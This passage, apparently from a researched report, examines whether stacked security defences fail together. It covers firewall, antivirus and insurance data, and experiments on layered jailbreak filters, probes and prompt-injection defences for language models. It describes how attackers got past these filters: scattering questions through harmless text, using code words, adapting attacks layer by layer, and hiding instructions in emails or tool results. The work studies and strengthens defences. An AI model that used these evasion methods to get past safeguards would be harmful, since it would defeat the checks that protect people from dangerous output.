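The exploits were all known attacks, many of them several years old, so the vendors had had a chance to prepare for them. The products would probably have missed more new ones. No attacker in the tests changed an exploit after a product blocked it. The average miss rates apply to an attacker who picks exploits at random from the collection. An attacker who has one of the eight exploits that beat every firewall can use it each time, making the joint miss rate 100% until a vendor fixes its product.

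The endpoint result is weak evidence of correlation because it rests on only 43 exploits. The difference between the predicted 20.5% and the measured 26.0% is about 2.4 exploits per pair. All 78 pairs faced the same 43 exploits, so a few unusual exploits could account for the difference. The network tests used many more exploits and give much stronger evidence.

The study also has no results for an endpoint product behind a network device, although many companies use this combination. The two kinds of test had too few exploits in common for a reliable comparison. Frei still warns in the summary that such combinations may not provide defence in depth. The study counts only missed exploits, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a second product adds.

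NSS Labs received no money from vendors for the study, but it had a commercial interest in the conclusion. Frei advises companies to choose products by how well specific combinations perform, which requires the kind of test data NSS Labs sells. The study gives the number of exploits each product missed, so readers can check some of the calculations.

### Newer tests of combinations

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory later tested the combination missing from the NSS Labs study, an endpoint product paired with a network product. In *Beyond the Hype*, Bridges, Oesch and colleagues (2020) sent 2,554 malicious and 982 harmless files to two products of each type. Individually, the products detected between 34% and 55% of the malicious files. Any pair of an endpoint and a network product detected about 60%, only slightly more than the best product alone.

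All four products together missed 37% of the malicious files. Each product missed at most 66%, so if their misses had been independent, the joint miss rate would have been no more than 0.66⁴, or 19%. The products shared some weaknesses. For example, none of them detected any polyglots, which are files that work as more than one file type. Most of the products were also much worse at detecting malicious files other than programs and Office documents. Products can share this weakness even if their vendors use different threat intelligence, because the weakness depends on which files the products are built to examine.

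Adding the network product as a second layer was still worth the money under the researchers' assumptions about the cost of attacks. Nearly all the alarms were correct, so it created little extra work, and in their cost model it saved a substantial amount with either endpoint product.

A larger test by the same laboratory shows why a company should be careful with published miss rates. In *AI ATAC 1* (Bridges, Weber and colleagues, 2023), most of the eight products detected only about half of 50,000 malicious files. A commercial testing company had reported an industry average of 99.8% for new malware. If two products with that detection rate failed independently, together they would miss four files in a million, whereas the pairs in the earlier Oak Ridge test missed about 40%. Correcting only for correlation wouldn't close that gap, because most of it comes from the individual miss rates,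 which depend heavily on the files that testers choose.

The larger test also found that products that look for the signatures of known malware detected only about 4% of never-before-seen malicious programs, while those based on machine learning detected about ten times as many. The signature products did at least as well on publicly known malware, so combining the two types could be more useful than combining products of the same type.

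The number of products a company should combine depends on the attacks and the costs. *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (2024) found, in simulations based on VirusTotal data, that three to seven scanners were optimal.

Choosing different kinds of product isn't always enough to improve detection, or even necessary. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors* (2026) tested pairs of tools that look for malicious code in npm, a public library of JavaScript software. Combining two tools with different classifiers gained nothing, because both used the same 140 features of the code and missed almost the same set of packages. Another pair worked well together even though both tools used machine learning. One used a language model's numerical representation of the code, while the other checked 24 yes-or-no features of the code's structure.

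## Measurements from live attacks on computer networks

The results of laboratory tests depend on which attacks the testers choose to send. Researchers can instead collect attacks that criminals are already sending and test several layers of safeguards against each one. Records of breaches and insurance claims are less direct evidence, since they show only whether organisations with more safeguards suffer fewer losses.

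### The Columbia University study

*Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth* (Boggs, Du and Stolfo, 2014) studies attacks in which opening a web page is enough to infect a computer. The layers of defense against these attacks are hard to compare because each examines something different. A spam filter reads the email that contains the link, a domain reputation service checks the web address against lists of suspicious sites, and an antivirus program scans the file that arrives. A collection of malicious files therefore can't test a spam filter. The Columbia researchers saved and linked the email, web traffic and file from each attack to test every layer on the same attacks.

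The researchers received about a million spam emails a day and used 160 deliberately vulnerable virtual computers to visit the links in them. They counted a visit as an infection if it left a new program on the computer. In five and a half weeks they recorded 1,463 infections from 730 emails. Most of the emails were slight variations of one another, and grouping the similar ones left 36 clusters, each presumably the work of one attacker.

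The researchers tested a spam filter, a network intrusion detector, four domain reputation services and 43 antivirus programs and engines. A product got credit for a cluster of attacks only if it detected all of them, because attackers can easily send more emails and need only one to succeed.

| Layer | Clusters stopped, out of 36 | Stopped among the 3 that the best antivirus and best domain service both missed |
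|---|---|---|
| Spam filter (SpamAssassin) | 31 | 3 |
| Best antivirus | 29 | 0 |
| Network intrusion detector (Snort) | 27 | 2 |
| Users (none of ten clicked the link) | 23 | 1 |
| Best domain reputation service | 22 | 0 |

The best antivirus and the best domain service together stopped 33 of the 36 clusters. The antivirus missed 7 and the domain service missed 14, so they would share about 2.7 misses (7/36 × 14/36 × 36) if their misses were independent. They actually shared 3. This is weak evidence of independence. Two unrelated products with these miss rates would share one to five misses about 97% of the time, so a moderate correlation could easily go unnoticed.

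On average, pairs of products overlapped slightly more than chance would predict, though some pairs overlapped less. Boggs and colleagues concluded that adding products that seem redundant could significantly improve security. Some of the negative correlations may be accidental, because with 36 clusters the correlation between two unrelated products will often be 0.17 above or below zero. The correlation between the best antivirus and an average product at first scan also cannot exceed about 0.33, so even a correlation of 0.1 would be almost a third of the way to complete overlap.

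The paper's example overestimates how many attacks two products detect together. It gives a combined detection rate of slightly less than 98% for products that detect 90% and 80% of attacks, with a correlation of 0.2. The earlier jailbreak example used the same figures and had a joint miss rate of 4.4%, so the correct combined rate is 95.6%.

### Late detections and user clicks

The average product detected 11.3 of the 36 clusters when it first scanned them. The researchers rescanned the same material for weeks as vendors updated their products, and the average rose to 27.3. Late detections came 5.7 days after the attack on average, although some products took more than three weeks.

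For new attacks, this delay matters much more than the overlap between products. Two average products that fail independently would both miss 47% of clusters at first scan but only 6% after the updates. A correlation of 0.2 between their failures would raise the 47% only to 51%. A tester who uses attacks that are a few weeks old could therefore greatly overestimate a stack's protection on the day an attack arrives. Late detection still has some value because a company can rescan saved files to find machines that attackers have already infected.

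To test users as a layer of defense, Boggs and colleagues replaced the dangerous links with harmless ones and sent one email from each cluster to ten people. Recipients clicked the links in 17 of the 360 emails. An average of 14 products detected the clusters that drew clicks, compared with about 15 for all clusters. The researchers found no significant correlation between clicks and what the products missed, though ten people per cluster is a small sample.

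Users add a useful layer when their mistakes are unrelated to the software's, but they rarely stop an entire campaign. If 100 employees get the email and each has a 5% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is about 99%.

### Why the results differ from the NSS Labs tests

In NSS Labs' 2013 tests, pairs of firewalls both missed 5.8 times as many exploits as independence predicts, which seems to contradict Columbia's finding of "slightly above chance". Much of the difference could come from the products' individual miss rates. The average Columbia product missed 69% of clusters at first scan, and at that rate a correlation of 0.2 raises the joint miss rate only 9% above what independence predicts. The firewalls missed only 4% of exploits, and at that rate the same correlation produces the full 5.8-fold increase, so the two sets of products could be equally correlated.

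The Columbia study also had too few clusters to detect rare shared failures. An average pair of the 2013 firewalls missed 0.87% of the exploits. At that rate, a pair would miss about a third of one cluster out of the Columbia study's 36. NSS Labs could find the eight exploits that passed every firewall because it sent 1,711 exploits.

Measured miss rates also depend on how misses are counted. NSS Labs counted each exploit separately, whereas the Columbia study counted a product as missing a whole cluster, which averaged about 40 infections, if it missed one attack in it. A product with a 98% chance of detecting each infection independently would detect all 40 only 45% of the time. Two products can also miss the same cluster when no single attack gets past both, for example if the antivirus misses the file from one email and the domain service misses the address in another. The Columbia method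 can therefore make a stack look weaker than it is. A company that tests AI filters on hundreds of rewordings of one jailbreak has to make the same choice. Counting each rewording separately gives the miss rate for a single random attempt, while counting the whole family as missed if any rewording gets through better represents an attacker who keeps trying.

The attacks were also different. The Columbia spam went to any address its senders could find, and Boggs and colleagues describe the attacks as fairly standard, perhaps even outdated. Several layers have a chance to detect a mass email with a suspicious address and a recognisable file. The researchers expect spam filters and domain reputation services to start failing against attackers who write to particular victims and use new, clean domains. The spam filter's excellent result came from widespread spam, so it may be a poor guide to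 how the filter would perform against such attackers. The method also excluded attacks that left no program on the computer, which every file scanner might miss.

The kinds of product can explain at most part of the remaining difference. Columbia combined different layers while NSS Labs compared similar ones, which might explain why the antivirus and the domain service worked well together. But it can't explain the average over all pairs, because 43 of the 49 products were antivirus, so about three quarters of the pairs consisted of two antivirus products.

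Like NSS Labs, the Columbia researchers didn't measure false alarms. On its *Security Metrics* page, Columbia University's IDS Lab warns that the data, from spring 2012, are unsuitable for testing current products. The method of linking each attack's traces across layers is more useful today than the detection rates.

### Combined antivirus engines and operating systems

In studies of antivirus engines, a few difficult attacks can strongly affect the results. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues tested engines in *Diversity for Security* (2011) with the same 1,599 malicious programs as in their 2012 study. Decoy computers had collected the programs in 2008, and the researchers submitted each one to the engines daily for up to 30 days. They first excluded six engines that missed more than 10% of submissions, so that bad engines wouldn't exaggerate the benefit of combining several. Among the other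 26, almost 25% of pairs and 52% of groups of three detected every program every day. No program got past more than 14 engines on any day, so any 15 engines would have caught everything.

In *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?*, Cukier, Gashi and colleagues (2013) repeated the test with 922 programs from August 2012 and the 35 best engines. Eight engines each missed fewer than one submission in 10,000, better than the best engine in 2008. But only about 12% of pairs and 24% of groups of three caught everything.

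The hardest malware got past 31 of the 35 engines. Those 31 engines form 465 of the 595 possible pairs, so a single program that got past all of them would be enough to keep 78% of the pairs from having a perfect detection record. The share of perfect pairs is a poor measure of ordinary protection, because a pair that misses one submission in 20,000 counts as a failure. It is a better measure of protection against an attacker who has that one program and can use it repeatedly.

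Cukier and colleagues also found that engines sometimes stopped detecting programs they had previously caught. One engine did this with 139 of the 922 programs. Vendors may have deleted detection rules that caused false alarms, or replaced many specific rules with fewer general ones. A second engine can still catch the missed programs if its vendor hasn't made the same change.

Requiring engines to agree reduces false alarms but takes more engines for the same detection. When one alarm was enough to block a program, groups needed about 15 engines before 90% of the possible groups caught everything. When two engines had to agree, they needed about 21. The data included no harmless files, so the researchers couldn't measure how many false alarms requiring agreement would prevent.

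Averages over many engines can hide groups that behave almost like one product. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, found that some groups of engines are strongly correlated and warned against treating their members as independent. They also found that engines researchers had hand-picked as trustworthy didn't always perform well.

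Newer data show that difficult attacks remain hard to detect over time. *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* followed 1,500 recent samples for 90 days. The average share of engines that detected a sample rose from 64% to almost 69% in the first month, then barely changed. In a larger set of about 635,000 samples, more than 21,000 belonged to a malware family called sload, and on average only 39% of engines detected each of them. Attackers can evidently use a type of malware widely without most engines detecting it.

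Organisations can also vary the systems they protect. Among 11 operating systems, several combinations shared few of the flaws recorded in the US National Vulnerability Database over 18 years. This variety helps if an attacker has to take over several machines, for instance because a service runs copies on different servers and accepts only answers that most of them give. If the attacker can steal the same confidential data from any one server, different operating systems only provide more flaws to choose from. An attack tree would represent the first case as an AND node and the second as an OR node.

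### Breach and insurance data

Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed 18 studies that compare organisations' security controls with outcomes such as insurance claims and infected computers. Woods and Seymour both have ties to the cyber insurer Coalition, whose report is one of the 18.

A survey of Israeli firms by Gandal and colleagues, which the review summarises, comes closest to measuring a whole stack. It linked six basic controls, including regular updates, strong passwords and encryption, to a fall from 80% to 42% in the share of firms that reported a cyberattack in the past year. Gandal and colleagues didn't report each control's separate effect, so the survey can't show whether the effects compounded. The figures could fit six controls that each cut the risk by about 10%, or one that nearly halved it and five that did nothing.

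A 2023 study by the insurance broker Marsh does give separate figures for each control. Firms that hardened their systems, for instance by turning off unnecessary features, were 5.58 times less likely to make an insurance claim. The figure was 2.92 for managing powerful accounts, 2.23 for monitoring individual computers, 1.76 for staff training, 1.56 for email filtering and 1.44 for multi-factor authentication, which asks users for further proof of identity, such as a code on their phone. Multiplying these figures almost certainly gives the wrong result for a firm with all six controls (more than 140 times less likely to make a claim), because Marsh tested the controls one at a time and firms that have one often have others. Each figure can therefore include some of the benefit of the other controls.

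This is confounding, where something other than the control being studied affects both who has the control and who suffers losses. Suppose half of all firms are careful and have a 10% chance of a breach each year, while the other half are careless and have a 30% chance. Suppose also that 80% of the careful firms and 20% of the careless ones buy a security product that does nothing. The buyers will have a breach rate of 14%, compared with 26% for the other firms. The product seems to cut the risk almost in half, roughly the same proportional fall as in the Israeli survey.

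Real data contain signs of this effect. Woods and Seymour cite a study in which 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication makes it harder to break into an account but has no obvious effect on whether a firm can recover its files. The difference is more likely to arise because firms that use it are also better prepared in other ways.

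Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) similarly reports that firms that regularly practised responding to a breach were 13% less likely to experience a serious incident, even though the drills mainly prepare them for what happens after a breach. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports Marsh McLennan's explanation that such drills often lead firms to invest in other protections. Careful firms may also be more likely to hold drills.

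Confounding can also make good controls look useless. Financial firms invest heavily in security but still suffer many attacks because criminals target them. Company size also distorts comparisons. In one study of web hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. A fair comparison needs firms of similar size that face similar attackers.

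Multi-factor authentication had the smallest effect of 11 controls in Marsh's study, though Microsoft found that it reduced the risk to individual accounts by 99%. Confounding may not be the only reason for its poor result in Marsh's study. Woods and Seymour suggest that firms may apply it inconsistently. If a firm uses it on 980 of its 1,000 accounts, an attacker can concentrate on the other 20. The large organisations that Marsh works with may also face more capable attackers. In a study of Google accounts, authentication using the owner's device prevented 94% of attacks that began with phishing but only 76% of targeted attacks.

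Later data from Marsh McLennan also suggest that coverage matters. Help Net Security reports that each 25% increase in the share of computers with monitoring software was associated with a further fall in breach risk, and that firms did better still if they let the software block attacks. Attackers looking for unprotected machines would produce this pattern, but careful firms probably also install the software more widely.

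None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial, which could separate a control's effect from the effects of the kind of firm that uses it. Even a trial based on insurance claims would leave the overlap between layers unknown, because claims record attacks that got past every layer and don't show which layers would have stopped the attacks that failed.

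## Experiments on stacked filters for language models

The developer of an AI service can test which layers stop an attack by sending the same attacks with different layers switched on. Researchers published several such tests in 2025 and 2026, some on filters against jailbreaks and others on defences against instructions hidden in documents.

### Filters, probes and attack success rates

Input and output filters are often language models that developers train to score how dangerous a text is. A probe is a much smaller classifier that takes as input the main model's internal activity, the numbers that model calculates while processing a conversation. The main model calculates these numbers anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation.

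Most experiments report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce a harmful answer. This is the joint miss rate of the whole service, including the model's own refusals. When researchers test a filter "alone", they normally leave those refusals in place, so multiplying the results for two filters counts the refusals twice. Suppose the model fails to refuse 50% of attacks and each of two filters independently misses 20%. Testing each filter alone gives an attack success rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. Multiplying the two results gives 1%, but the correct rate with both filters is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2%.

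The share of attacks a filter blocks can also overstate how much protection it adds. In one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, on the small model Llama 2, a probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but hardly changed the number of harmful answers, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known stack of filters, built at Anthropic to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what to allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and what to block, such as advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model uses the rules to write harmful and harmless examples, and the developers train an input filter and an output filter on them. The output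 filter updates its score with every token (a word or part of a word), so it can stop an answer midway. The developers also train the input filter to block requests for coded answers, which the output filter might not recognise as dangerous.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. About 183 people actively participated, for an estimated total of 4,720 hours (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gave. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

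A later version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it cut the attack success rate from 86% to less than 5%. The 183 participants never attacked this version, so the thousands of hours of failed attacks and the small increase in refusals were measured on different systems.

Sharma and colleagues also took a sample of the participants' prompts and ran them with different layers in place.

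| Layers in place | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| The model's own refusals | About 14% |
| Refusals and input filter | 2% |
| Refusals, input filter and output filter | 0.5% |

Without filters, the model gave a harmful answer to only 16% of these prompts, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filters. The input filter stopped about 86% of the attacks that the model didn't refuse, and the output filter stopped 75% of the rest, so about 3.5% got past both. Both filters clearly contributed, but the test doesn't show whether they failed independently, because the paper gives no figure for the output filter without the input filter. If they failed independently, the output filter alone would let through about 25% of the attacks. If it would let through less than that, the two filters tend to miss the same attacks.

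Some failures occurred even though the filters recognised the danger. A programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. In automated tests of the later version, the system blocked 96.7% of about 10,000 attacks, but 117 of those blocks came only after harmful information had appeared. Counting these late blocks as misses raises the miss rate from 3.3% to about 4.5%.

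### Combining a probe with a separate classifier

Further testing at Anthropic found attacks that exploited the separation between the input and output filters. Attackers got a question past the input filter by scattering pieces of it through harmless text. They also had the model use innocent code words, which were hard for the output filter to interpret because it couldn't see the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced both filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together. This single layer did at least as well as the two it replaced.

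Getting past the filters also made the model's answers less accurate. Two attacks that scattered the question and disguised the answer lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% for one attack and 49% for the other. This is a benefit of the filters, because a wrong answer about a weapon is less dangerous than a correct one, but an attack success rate that counts any harmful answer does not measure it.

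The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair, so the researchers next tried a cascade, similar to the hierarchy of monitors that Google DeepMind proposed. A cheap classifier reads every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a better classifier, which decides whether to block them. In this experiment, the first classifier sent on about 10% of traffic. A cascade mainly saves money, and its first classifier has to be very sensitive because the second never sees the harmful exchanges that the first misses.

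The most interesting result for layering came from adding a probe. Cunningham and colleagues tested classifiers on about 7,000 saved exchanges in which people had tried to get weapons information. They set every classifier and every combination to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations. This makes the comparison fair, because a pair of filters could otherwise look better just by refusing more.

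Attacks succeeded against the probe alone about 1.4% of the time, only slightly more often than against a separate classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging the two scores gave a substantially lower attack success rate than either alone. Averaging the Haiku classifier's score with that of another separate classifier helped much less, although this pair cost more to run. The probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. All three were trained on the same kind of examples, so adding the probe probably helped more because it reads internal activity instead of text.

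If a score above zero means danger, a probe score of +3 and a classifier score of −1 average +1, so the system blocks the exchange. Scores of +1 and −3 average −1, so the system allows it, although it would have been blocked if either classifier could block an exchange alone. With averaging, the score further from zero decides the outcome in either direction, which lets the pair catch more attacks without refusing more harmless requests.

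The researchers chose the weights for the average on the same exchanges they used for the test, which inflates the result, but equal weights worked almost as well. More importantly, the attacks were fixed, so nobody could adapt them to the new pair. Anthropic then had people attack a complete system. In it, a probe read everything and sent about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier, and the system averaged their scores. After an estimated 1,736 hours, the attackers had found one serious weakness, an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

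| System | Computing cost, compared with the old pair | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per million attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

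The savings in computing are large and certain, but the differences in security are not. If the old pair and the final system were equally vulnerable, chance would favour the final system by at least this much about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. Nobody attacked the probe or the classifier separately under the same conditions, so the human tests can't show how much combining them helped against attackers who adapt. Experts outside the reward programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for the cascade that had no probe.

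Google DeepMind developed a similar combination to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a probe decides clear cases by itself and passes uncertain ones to a language model. The combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, while using the language model for less than 10% of prompts. It can do this because the probe is sometimes right about a clear case that the language model would have got wrong. However, the error bars are wide, and the researchers write that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

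### Measured combinations and the product rule

Unlike the Anthropic and Google papers, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) gives enough separate results to compare its combinations with the product rule. Luo and Han tested 15 defences, alone and in many combinations, using five jailbreak methods selected from 19. The target models for this part were Vicuna and GPT-3.5, two old models that jailbreaks often beat.

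Luo and Han report how much each defence reduced attack success, so the figures already leave out attacks that the model would have refused. Each prediction in this table is the product of the shares of successful attacks that remained with each filter alone, except in the last row, where it is the product of the results for the two pairs.

| Filters | Predicted share remaining | Measured share remaining | Measured ÷ predicted |
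|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter and PromptGuard, on inputs | 37.2% | 30.4% | 0.8 |
| PromptGuard and WildGuard, on inputs | 9.2% | 13.3% | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard and WildGuard, on outputs | 9.6% | 16.3% | 1.7 |
| Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, on outputs | 3.2% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| A pair of input filters followed by a pair of output filters | 2.9% | 5.4% | 1.9 |

The output filters in the table are all language models that judge whether a conversation is harmful, and they catch many of the same attacks. GuardReasoner alone stopped 67% of the attacks, but only 18% of those that got past Llama Guard and WildGuard. The perplexity filter, which looks for improbable sequences of words instead of harmful meaning, stopped only 19% alone. It and PromptGuard together stopped slightly more than the product rule predicts.

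These ratios are approximate. The figures are averages over five attack methods and two models, and part of the overlap may come from methods that were hard for every filter to stop. Luo and Han also allowed 5 to 80 tries per request, depending on the method, and counted an attack as successful if any try worked. Two filters can therefore both fail on a request even if no single try gets past both.

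The larger stacks also refused more harmless requests. On newer models, stacks of four and six defences refused 7% to 8% of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about a fictional character's credit card. PromptGuard and WildGuard together refused 1.2%.

Unlike Luo and Han, Alotaibi and Ahmed designed their attacks to defeat particular stacks, using an automated search that had information about which safeguards were in use. Their main target was Vicuna with seven safeguards, the stack whose false refusals had been much higher than its separate layers suggested. One safeguard alone, a guard model that reads both the request and the answer, cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. With all seven, the rate was 2.3%, or two fewer successes in 300 attempts, so the other six added no measurable protection.

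Without the guard model, attacks succeeded on 65% of requests against the best single layer and 57% against all six layers together. Alotaibi and Ahmed had predicted 47%, the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded against every layer separately. They attribute the shortfall, more than half of the expected improvement, to interactions between layers, but luck in the attack search could explain much of it. Two runs of the same search against the unprotected model each succeeded on about 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, so both succeeded on only about 67%. The same prediction method would therefore show two safeguards that do nothing lowering the success rate from about 74% to about 67%.

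Several of the safeguards did almost nothing. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same 800 attack prompts through each layer, two of the seven had no effect, one blocked 7 prompts and another blocked 30, while the guard model blocked 786. A correlation between two idle layers doesn't show whether their methods are similar, because both pass on whatever the model answers.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's results for probes look very different from Anthropic's. One of their probes blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests but none of the 300 attack prompts based on them. Their search could check each candidate prompt against the probe and return only those that passed, whereas Anthropic's saved attacks were fixed. Anthropic's probe also read every layer of a much stronger model. The two studies are therefore compatible, and they suggest companies shouldn't let attackers test prompts directly against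 a probe.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried a second attack, in which a language model read the target's replies and rewrote the request. It succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first attack, with only about a thirtieth as many tries. A company that tested only the first attack would have greatly overestimated how well the guard model, its most important layer, worked.

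### Instructions hidden in documents

An input filter that checks only the user's message can't stop prompt injection, because the malicious instructions arrive in an email or web page that the model reads. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* illustrates this with assumed detection rates. Adding such a filter lowers the success rate of hidden-instruction attacks only from 80% to 76%, and adding an output filter as well lowers it to 42%.

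In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) placed two filters between an agent and its tools. One removes unnecessary private information from what the agent sends to a tool, and the other removes suspicious instructions from what the tool returns. They tested both on AgentDojo, a standard collection of tasks and attacks, with GPT-4o as the agent.

| Filters | Attack success rate | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
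|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 83% |
| On what the agent sends | 18.2% | 70% |
| On what the tool returns | 0% | 74% |
| Both | 0% | 58% |

The second filter made the agent much less useful without stopping any more of these attacks. It could still help against other attacks, but this test can't measure that because one filter already stopped every attack in it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues warn that the attacks in such collections are weak and propose stronger ones that adapt to the defence.

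*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. Nothing leaked with an output filter alone or with a full stack that included it. When the researchers removed the filter from the stack, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused leaks. The other layers would therefore limit the damage if the filter stopped working, though they made no visible difference while it worked. Even no leaks in 5,000 independent attacks would be compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 0.06%.

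Some stacks work well because each layer guards a different attack route. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) describes a multi-agent system with separate defences for messages between agents, material from tools and attempts to gain extra permissions. A fourth defence looks for unusual behaviour that the others miss. The paper reports that the four defences together cut the attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

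The product rule is the wrong comparison for a system in which each defence covers a different attack route. Suppose attacks are spread equally over four routes and each of four defences stops everything on a different one. Each defence misses 75% of all attacks, and multiplying the miss rates gives a combined miss rate of 32%, but together the defences miss nothing. If one defence fails, however, every attack on its route gets through, and an attacker can choose that route.

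The largest test with human attackers was a public contest run by Microsoft and academic researchers. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 people tried more than 460,000 times to make a simulated email assistant send an unauthorised message. The participants knew which defences they faced, which included a text classifier, a probe, a language model acting as a judge, and special marking of untrusted text. Some levels of the contest used all of these defences at once, which significantly reduced the number of successful attacks.

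Abdelnabi and colleagues also found that emails that got past the detectors were much less likely than detected emails to make the assistant send the message. Instructions clear enough for the assistant to follow tend to be easier to recognise, so an attacker who disguises them from one layer may make them less effective against another. Layers that place conflicting demands on an attacker can therefore compound, even when they read the same text. But text classifiers caught only 60% to 68% of attacks, while the judge caught 99.4%, so much of a full stack's strength could have come from the judge.

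### Attackers, models, requests and judges

An attack success rate describes how a stack performed against particular attackers with the time and information they had, so it can change if any of these do. In *STACK* (2026), a study by the research group FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a pipeline that stopped every standard attack on a set of clearly harmful requests. It let 71% through when they built the attack one layer at a time, and 33% when they prepared it without access to the pipeline. Fixed collections of attacks can mislead even about a single layer. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested a model that Meta had trained to resist hidden instructions, and it failed on 32% of the attacks from the contest, after failing less than 5% of the time on older collections.

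Researchers often use small, weak models for these experiments because measuring overlap requires many failures. Luo and Han tried leading commercial models in pilot runs, but the attacks almost never succeeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed had a similar problem with Llama 2, which refuses much more readily than Vicuna. Their seven safeguards let through none of 300 attacks on it, but they also refused every harmless test prompt, and the model alone had already refused half of the harmless prompts. In production systems, finding one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts is reassuring, but it provides almost no evidence about which layers fail together.

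Results from small models don't necessarily hold for other models. Luo and Han repeated their test on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and their three recommended stacks still reduced attack success by 85% to 100%. But these newer models are also small, and the test used the same five attack methods.

The choice of requests affects both the success rate and how much the layers' failures appear to overlap. In Anthropic's first test, more than 30 reports contained a sufficiently detailed answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main experiment, differences between requests explained 69% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, mixing easy and hard requests makes any two layers' failures look correlated. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how easily each request worked on the unprotected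 model, most of the correlation between the weaker safeguards disappeared. A company worried about a particular weapon should therefore test questions about that weapon, since an average over many kinds of harm can be far too high or too low.

Researchers usually use another language model to judge which answers are harmful. Sharma and colleagues gave their judge a list of facts that a dangerous answer would contain. Participants learned to score highly with very long answers full of loosely related technical detail, so some of the apparent successes were probably not very useful to an attacker.

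Judges can also err in the other direction. Alotaibi and Ahmed's judge refused to assess 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second model classified 167 of those as harmful. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have made most of the safeguards look 7 to 9 percentage points better. When the same judge assessed an answer twice, its verdict changed in 4.7% of cases. Errors of this size hardly affect a comparison between 74% and 3%, but they can greatly distort the measured attack success rate of a strong stack. If the true rate is 0.1% and the judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, the measured rate will be about 1.1%, and about ten of every eleven apparent successes will be mistakes.

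## Shared mistakes among AI models and alignment techniques

Most of the filters and judges in those experiments are language models, and so are the services they protect. Using a filter from another developer can avoid overlapping misses only if different developers' models make different mistakes. Researchers have tested this mainly with exam-style questions, because these have known answers and results on the same questions already exist for hundreds of models.

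### How often models give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question incorrectly. They used public results for 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from Hugging Face, and for 71 models on about 14,000 questions from Helm, a Stanford project that compares models. On the Hugging Face questions, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. On the Helm questions, which have fewer options, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with an expected 33%.

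Some of this agreement comes from the questions. A multiple-choice question often has one wrong option that seems right to almost everyone, so two unrelated models may both choose it. The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong, which matters more for layered safeguards. A filter can only label an input harmful or harmless, so two filters that miss the same attack always give the same wrong answer.

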